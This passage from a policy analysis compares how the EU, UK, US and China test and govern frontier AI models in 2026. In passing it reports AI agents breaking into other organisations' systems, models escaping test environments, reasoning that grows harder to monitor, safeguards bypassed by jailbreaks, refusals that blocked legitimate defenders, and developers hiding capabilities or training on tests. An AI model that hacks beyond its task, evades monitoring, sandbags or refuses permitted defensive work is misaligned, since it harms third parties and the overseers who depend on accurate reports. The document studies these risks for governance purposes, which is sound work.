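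The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that legal experts disagree on whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life.

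A request for information lets officials compare a company's answers with its framework, but it is not a finding that the company broke the law. An incorrect or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. The Commission has also drafted procedures that would let it order urgent interim measures where there is a risk of serious damage, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

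It is doubtful that the Office has enough people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit, along with higher pay and headhunting like that used by AISI in Britain. A panel of 60 independent experts now supports the Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and a new channel lets whistleblowers report suspected breaches. These will help, but an official who suspects that a company's tier is too lenient still has to understand the company's tests well enough to explain why.

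cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Like Narayan's appeal to developers in Britain, this leaves the company to decide whether its system is very dangerous.

### Should developers write their own criteria?

Defenders of the code accept that companies choose their own limits, but argue that it matters most that they choose them early. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company with predefined criteria cannot loosen them to suit a model it is about to release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the code will push companies towards safer practices. There is also a practical case for letting companies set the limits, since developers know their models best and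 a numerical limit that officials wrote into law in 2025 might have been useless by the end of 2026.

CSET overstates how firmly the criteria bind companies. The code lets companies update their frameworks, and nothing in it expressly prevents a company from raising a tier after seeing a model's test results. The company would have to explain the change in a log, justify the new tier and give the AI Office the revised framework within five working days, which makes a convenient revision more embarrassing. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

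Martino Lena (2026) raises a different objection in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that companies present value judgements as technical findings. For example, when a model refuses a dangerous task during a test, the tester cannot tell whether it could have completed it. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, and so assumed that the model was capable. This is cautious, but a company that counted refusals as failures could place the same model in a lower tier.

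Martino Lena also gives a less reassuring example. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model and relied mainly on its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend. The company said it would not accept any further loss of monitoring. More testing could measure how much monitoring had been lost, but deciding how much loss was acceptable would still require judgment.

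Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which companies make such judgements, and to require companies to explain each decision. Officials could then see which companies are regularly more permissive than others. This reform would be useful, require fairly few resources, and reveal the difference between the two companies in the hospital example. Officials still would not know which company was right, and Martino Lena doubts that regulators should try to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast.

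The code's drafters called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, and it is clearly stronger than the Seoul commitments. A signatory has to give the government its reasons, let outsiders test the model in most cases, and answer to an authority that can fine it. Because the code requires tiers to be "appropriate", the AI Office could also reject one as too lenient. To do that consistently, it would need its own view of how much risk is acceptable, and neither the Act nor the code provides one.

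## Comparison with what is already available

A regulator can avoid naming an acceptable level of risk by comparing a new model with what people already have. By this standard, a system is safe enough if its marginal risk is small, meaning it adds little to the harm people could already do with other models, a search engine or a textbook. A chatbot that explains how nerve agents affect the body adds almost no risk, because pharmacology textbooks already cover this. The marginal risk may be large if it can also work out why someone's attempt to make a nerve agent failed, which no textbook can do. California's vetoed SB 1047 similarly excluded harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere.

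### The debate over open weights

This standard became prominent in 2024, when American officials were considering whether to restrict open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed to judge these models by their marginal risk. (Kapoor and another of the authors, Arvind Narayanan, went on to write *AI as Normal Technology*.) Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises:

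1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. Set out the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was too limited to establish the marginal risk. Researchers disagreed partly because they had covered different steps under different assumptions. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that the method does not include exact criteria for the final judgement, so two people could complete all six steps, agree on the marginal risk and still disagree about whether it was too much.

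The fourth step is harder than it looks. Suppose researchers set two groups of novices the same laboratory task, and 4% succeed with the internet alone while 6% succeed with the internet and a new model (these figures are invented). The researchers would need nearly 1,900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The result also depends on what the first group may use. If those novices also had last year's model and 5.5% of them succeeded, the new model's marginal risk would fall from two percentage points to half a point, even though the new model had not changed.

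The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted the standard in a report to the White House in July 2024. It assessed the risks of open-weight models only "relative to risks from other existing technologies, including closed weight models". NTIA considered restricting the weights, monitoring the models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency opposed restrictions and asked the government to collect evidence and keep the option of acting later.

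NTIA admitted that marginal risks and benefits were "extremely difficult" to quantify, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It also acknowledged that the protections on closed models might matter a great deal. If they do, an open-weight model can add considerable risk even when a closed model is equally capable, because the closed model will refuse many requests that the open one answers.

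The dispute returned in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier. The White House accused Chinese companies of improperly copying American models and hinted at sanctions or a ban on American firms using theirs. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that within about a week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. Anthropic has long argued that open-weight models lack guardrails against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Critics reply that building a biological weapon involves practical obstacles that no model removes. This argument about marginal risk is much weaker for malware, which a capable model can write almost for free.

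### If a rival releases first

OpenAI applies the comparison to its own safeguards. When it announced the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first:

- "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed"
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
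- assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability and linked to the 2025 announcement.

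The clause drew criticism when it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). However, its third condition is stricter than it seems. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse OpenAI's model, and those who fail then try a rival's. OpenAI's safeguards let through 1 attempt in 1,000, and the rival's let through 1 in 10. If failing with one model doesn't affect the chance of success with the other, about 101 people succeed in total. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to let through 1 attempt in 20, they would still be twice as protective as the rival's, but about 145 people would succeed, an increase of more than 40%.

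So a rival's weak safeguards are a poor excuse for weakening one's own, unless the rival has almost none, in which case nearly everyone OpenAI refused would succeed anyway. But OpenAI decides what counts as a "meaningful" increase, and it would make that decision while losing customers to the rival. There is some evidence that it will accept such losses. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

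### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company mostly compares its new model with one of its own earlier models, called a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company rarely knows enough about a competitor's closed model to use it as a reference.

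A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that produce "no material increase in the systemic risk".
- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

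The company can then skip the external evaluation it would otherwise need. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, or publish a summary of its model report.

This makes sense for a family of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small versions together. If the company has shown that the largest is safe and puts similar safeguards on the others, fully evaluating the smaller ones would probably reveal little.

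The exemption for older models is harder to defend, because a model can serve as the reference even if no one has assessed it under the code. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

The code also compares a model with the whole market. A company need not follow the code's security rules for a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download, since thieves would gain little by stealing it.

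### Why withhold what anyone can download?

That reasoning about thieves is also the main argument for the whole standard. If a criminal can already download an equally useful model, withholding a new one protects no one and deprives everybody else of its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues list innovation, competition and transparency among the benefits of open models. A regulator who ignored the alternatives could spend years blocking harmless releases while the dangerous models stayed online.

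Refusals can hurt the people they are meant to protect. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests. It used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in its defence instead, as @IT recounts. GLM's marginal benefit was large because the closed models had refused to help.

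The argument is strongest when the existing alternative is just as capable, just as easy to use and impossible to withdraw. A closed model on a rival's servers does not meet the last condition, because a government can order the rival to restrict it.

### How small increases add up

Ziosi and colleagues worry that a series of small additions can raise the total risk unnoticed. The total climbs even faster if the limit on each addition is a percentage of the current risk. Suppose people face a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted catastrophe, and a regulator permits any release that raises the current risk by no more than 10%. If ten companies release models in turn and each uses the full allowance, the risk grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, to about 2.6 in 1,000 each year.

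The increases grow because each company adds 10% to a higher level of risk. The tenth release adds more than twice as much risk as the first. After 25 releases, the risk would be nearly 11 times its original level.

The EU's provision could allow the same drift. A company might treat its second model as similarly safe to the first, disregarding a minor increase in capability, and then use the second as the reference for a third. The code does not expressly forbid this. If the AI Office noticed the chain, it could object that a model excused from external evaluation has not completed the full assessment and so cannot be a reference, or that the accumulated increase is no longer minor.

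Comparison can also fail when no single release appears to increase the danger. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can point to the other's model to show that its own adds almost no danger. Both would be right, but the danger would not exist without the two releases.

### A baseline that moves every three months

NTIA wanted the government to track how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated this lag from scores on a general index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November.

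At that pace, a model that adds a lot of risk at release may add almost none three months later, although neither the model nor its safeguards have changed. A company could wait for an open-weight model to catch up and then argue that its own safeguards were pointless. The EU's security exemption would start to cover today's best models about as quickly. If the open-weight frontier raised the risk by 10% every three months, the ten steps in the example would take two and a half years.

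Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The private benchmarks may reflect real ability better. None of these estimates measures dangerous abilities separately, so a regulator would still need to check whether an open model has the particular ability at issue.

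Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and a recommended set-up uses 64 or more specialised chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). A well-funded state could easily run it, but a lone attacker would probably have to rent access from a company, which could refuse.

Even a short lag has some value. If a closed model can find flaws in hospital software, three months of restricted access gives engineers time to fix many of them before an open-weight model can find them too. The same delay helps much less in biology, where defences take longer to build.

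### Comparing every model with the same starting point

The obvious solution is to use a fixed baseline. A regulator would choose a date, estimate the risk people faced then, and compare every later release with that level instead of with the latest models. Suppose the regulator allows a total increase of 50%. In the earlier example, the first four releases together raise the risk by 46% and go ahead. The fifth would bring the total increase to 61%, so the regulator blocks it.

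But the fifth company's model may be no more dangerous than the fourth's. If the fourth is open-weight, criminals already have it and blocking the fifth may protect almost nobody, which was the reason for comparing models with the alternatives. The fifth company may also have the best safeguards and be blocked because four less careful rivals used up the allowance.

The baseline also becomes harder to estimate as it ages. Researchers can give a control group an old model, but they cannot recreate the criminals, software and defences of two years earlier. If hospitals have since halved their losses from attacks, somebody has to decide whether that justifies allowing more dangerous models or whether the public should keep the benefit.

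A regulator could use each comparison for a different decision. It could use the fixed baseline to judge when total risk has grown too high and the whole industry needs stronger safeguards, and marginal risk to judge whether restricting a particular model would help. This avoids punishing the fifth company for risk the first four created, but it works only if the regulator has authority over all five.

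Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed similar standards for the companies themselves, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Under these shared standards, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed a set level of capability. Cautious companies would no longer be at a disadvantage, which would remove much of the reason for a clause about rivals. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the standards and what part governments would play.

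Any such standard would have to include Chinese developers to slow the baseline's advance much. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the closed frontier. If only American companies stopped publishing weights, people could still download the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is three months behind.

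## Government testing before release, with and without a pass mark

Chinese companies, which publish some of the world's most capable open-weight models, cannot offer a chatbot to the Chinese public until it passes a test with published pass marks. British and American officials also test models before release and focus far more on hacking and weapons, but neither government has said what result would be good enough.

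### China's pass marks

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers almost any chatbot open to the public. The company runs the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, then submits the results through the regulator's provincial office. Officials also test the model with their own questions. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

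The pass marks are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies follow it because officials use it to judge their filings.

| Test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Human check of training data | 4,000 random items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Software check of training data | 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable |
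| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | no more than 5% refused |

The last two rows cover two errors, answering questions the model should refuse and refusing questions it should answer. A company could easily make a chatbot safe in the government's sense by having it refuse every question about Chinese politics or history. The standard prevents this by requiring the model to answer ordinary questions on those subjects.

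An answer is acceptable if it avoids 31 listed risks. Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information are among the eight classed as breaches of "core socialist values". Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial wrongs (such as copyright infringement), violations of people's rights to privacy or reputation, and unreliable answers from services in sensitive fields such as medicine.

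The pass marks are less strict than they look. A model passes the refusal test if it answers up to 15 of the 300 forbidden questions, so a model that refuses only 93% of such questions on average would pass about one time in ten by chance. A model could also pass without refusing any questions about one of the risks. The bank of forbidden questions must include at least 20 questions on each of 17 of the risks, but 20 questions are only 4% of a bank of 500. If a risk had only 20 questions, a model that answered all of them and refused all the others would usually still pass.

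A bigger limitation is that the test reveals little about what a model could do for a determined expert. A question about making a bomb could well fall under terrorism, but the examiner records only whether the model answers it. The standard has no test of whether a model can break into a network, help design a pathogen or escape its developer's control. The 2024 technical document that preceded it told companies to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these.

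China addresses such risks only in nonbinding documents. The government's standards committee discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in September 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have gone further and proposed "red lines" for frontier models, with "yellow lines" as early warnings. The Interim Measures also exempt research and internal use that involves no service to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore build a very dangerous model and use it privately without submitting it for testing, and the laboratory's public chatbot could still pass by giving polite, politically acceptable answers.

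### AISI's voluntary tests

Britain began by testing for the dangers that the Chinese test leaves out. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release, and Britain set up AISI to do the testing. AISI tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they could act on their own, and how easily people could get round their safeguards.

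AISI also said early on that it would not certify any system as safe. It is not a regulator, its tests cover only some dangers, and the science was not advanced enough to support certification. Companies could also have used a certificate to deflect blame after an accident.

Access to models was a problem from the start. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* raised concerns that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models before release. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access and publish the company's reasons. This sanction was modest, but it was almost the only one available because the companies had broken no law.

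That same month AISI published its first results, for five models identified only by colour. All five were highly vulnerable to simple attempts to get round their safeguards. Later in 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and named them.

Ministers came to describe AISI as the part of British policy that acts early. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system from deployment if it posed significant risks. Narayan's main example was a law on automated decisions about people. In evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan said that most other regulators check compliance afterwards, while AISI assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks. When Chakrabarti observed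 that Britain had no system of prior approval like the one for medicines, Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine.

Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which was enough to show that it had the ability. Ten failures would have been much weaker evidence that it lacked the ability, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and a criminal can make many more than ten attempts in a few weeks. Testers may also fail to find the instructions or tools that bring out a model's full ability.

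### Losing access and getting it back

In 2026 the threat to AISI's work came from the American government. In June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access, although it had let similar American organisations test the model. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

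Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The request conflicted with the companies' promise at Bletchley to cooperate with AISI, and it came from a more powerful government than the UK's.

The administration changed its mind within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, said a recent summit with King Charles III had got ministers and technology executives talking. Asked how long the arrangement would last, the minister said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the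 permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

A British law requiring testing would not have solved this problem by itself, because an American company caught between two governments might have stayed out of Britain. The episode is still awkward for ministers who rely on AISI as their early safeguard, because Britain's best information about the most capable models depended on the goodwill of a few companies and the White House. For a few weeks in September, Britain did not have the full goodwill of either.

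### The December result

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

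Under these conditions, the result is strong evidence about the models' inherent risk but weaker evidence about the residual risk, which depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards work and how well real companies defend themselves. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at the higher rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies tighter limits to users it considers high-risk.

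A result like this can trigger safeguards within OpenAI. AISI considered that it supported the company's own "Critical" rating for both models, and OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development as well as at release for models with that rating. But OpenAI had already given Astra the rating in September, so the test only confirmed that decision.

In the EU, the AI Office could ask OpenAI whether the finding undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, and order the company to restrict the models if its answers were poor. In the United States, officials could treat the models as "covered" under the June executive order, which lets the government examine a model early but not block its release.

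In Britain, no one has to act on AISI's test results. AISI can tell ministers and the company what it found, and the NCSC can warn hospitals and banks, but neither can suspend a release. Both models were already on sale by December. The government's proposed clause on AI agents would not change this, since on Miller's account it applies after an incident, and a successful test is not an incident. Some British politicians want a statutory regulator to close this gap.

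Even a regulator with the power to suspend the models would have had trouble knowing whether to do so, because nobody had decided beforehand what should follow from the test result. The company might have to show that its safeguards stop all but a stated share of attacks, limit the model to vetted defenders for a few months, or withdraw it. Ministers, like the companies that set their own tiers under the EU code, would do better to choose before they know whose model is affected.

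### Executive Order 14409

The American government's civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for pre-release testing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By then, Mythos Preview's skill at hacking had alarmed officials. President Trump, who had promised to free the industry from regulation, withdrew a draft order on testing hours before its signing ceremony in May because of worries that it would slow American companies in the race with China. Just Security reported that the version he signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause saying that it created no mandate.

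Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials but makes the final decision.
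3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks.

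The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model.

The benchmark therefore has a threshold but no pass mark. Officials would like to examine models that score above the threshold, but the order sets no standard a model must meet before they finish examining it. Because the benchmark measures hacking, a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold.

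The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order rejects an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines, but builds what such an agency would need most, a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. That seems right, but an agency that approves medicines also needs a rule for deciding which ones are safe enough, and such a rule is harder to add later than a benchmark.

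The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model were too narrow, or if 30 days were too short to find the danger. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract hackers.

### The unpublished framework

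Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it only from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August, where staff showed the document to selected companies but would not let them scan or photograph it.

According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems.

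One person familiar with the document described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies would not have to tell the public about real-world incidents caused by models still awaiting release. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

Open models are outside the framework, which expressly does not restrict them after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Hoefer has a point, since a Chinese company has little reason to seek the US government's favor. Even so, the government asked to review the models it could most easily restrict later and left out open models, which nobody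 can recall after release.

By mid-October the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) was asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

### Licensing in practice

Ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department took action that led Anthropic to suspend a model already on sale. Amazon researchers had reportedly got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and made it do forbidden cyber tasks. The department used its power over exports to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

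The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things, a claim about marginal risk. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official said the government had used export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". The government never published its evidence or the standard it applied.

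It lifted the controls at the end of June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations.

OpenAI seems to have learned from this. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, and said the government had requested this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

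The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to a licensing system in practice. It says the government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it, and that companies have seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute makes a similar complaint in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray had predicted in June that a voluntary scheme with wide participation could become an expected standard of care.

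The administration can reply that a company can legally decline a review, that the order expressly forbids a permit system, and that no court or statute would support one. It can also say that it used export controls once, to address a specific weakness, and removed them within three weeks. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

On balance, the critics are right about the largest American developers, which have to plan around a threat that the government has already carried out once. But they would be wrong to say that the country now licenses frontier AI, because open models and smaller companies are largely outside the system. A proper licence would also give applicants protections that this arrangement lacks, since they could usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal.

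In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes adding those protections. Officials would have to finish a review by a fixed date, choose from a short list of decisions and give their reasons in writing. The developer could appeal to another authority. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

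That default puts the burden of proof on the government, so a company can release its model if officials have found nothing conclusive after 30 days. A Chinese company in the same position cannot open its service until the filing is complete. De Mooy's default protects companies from officials who delay for political reasons, but it also allows a dangerous model to be released whenever the testers are too slow.

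Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the reversals themselves have weakened safety and governance worldwide. A company that cannot predict what officials will object to has little reason to spend money on meeting their standard. Several senators argued similarly in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that clear rules would strengthen national security because companies and their customers would know what to expect.

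### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. Trump had just told officials to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

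Each company committed itself to four layers of control, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*:

- internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking by the model itself
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix them if they don't
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
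- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them

The Accord covers more than the June order, because it extends to biology and training, but nobody can enforce it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

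The Accord also does not set a limit on risk. The external auditor assesses whether a company's safeguards work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer aimed to stop half of all attempts at misuse and did so, the auditor would find that its safeguards worked as intended.

### What each test can prove

| Test | What a bad result shows | What a good result shows |
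|---|---|---|
| Chinese assessment | The service gives forbidden answers, or refuses ordinary questions, too often | It handled a sample of listed subjects acceptably |
| AISI capability test | The model can do a dangerous task under test conditions | The testers did not get it to do the task |
| NSA benchmark | The model is good enough at hacking to deserve a closer look | Its score was below a secret line |
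| Audit under the Accord | The company's controls do not work as it intended | They do, whatever the company intended |

Only the Chinese test's result determines what happens next, which is possible because the test uses questions that examiners can score easily. A government could combine the two approaches by using AISI's kind of test to measure what a model can do, then requiring the model's safeguards to reach a stated score against skilled attackers. That score would be based on the same rough estimates as any other limit on risk, but companies would know what they had to do and ministers would know when to act.

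### How much to keep secret

The White House had some reason to classify its benchmark, because developers can train their models on published questions, either deliberately or by accident when the questions end up in the training data. Suppose a model answers 10% of dangerous requests, and an agency publishes the requests it will use as a test. If the developer trains the model until it answers only 1% of the test requests, it may still answer nearly 10% of the requests that real criminals make.

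The Chinese system is vulnerable to this problem because a company can use its own question bank for the assessment. Officials partly remedy this by testing the model with questions they keep private.

American agencies have started to build tests that developers cannot see. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI explains that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the test better than the skill. Scale and CAISSI withheld the data for DualChem, their chemistry test of 600 questions with both harmless and dangerous applications. In trials, about 30 models mostly answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous. Developers could have hidden this by training on the questions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent agency, also launched a programme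 in July that tests models on undisclosed data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Secrecy has a second benefit for tests of hacking and weapons, since a detailed question can itself teach a criminal something.

Neither argument justifies hiding the threshold. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government has published limits such as the length of an encryption key while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Suppose a developer knows that the threshold is the ability to take over a defended network, but has never seen the networks used in the test. The developer can get below the threshold only by making the model less capable, which is harmless, or by hiding what the model can do. Hiding capabilities is a real danger, but a developer willing to cheat could try it under a secret threshold too.

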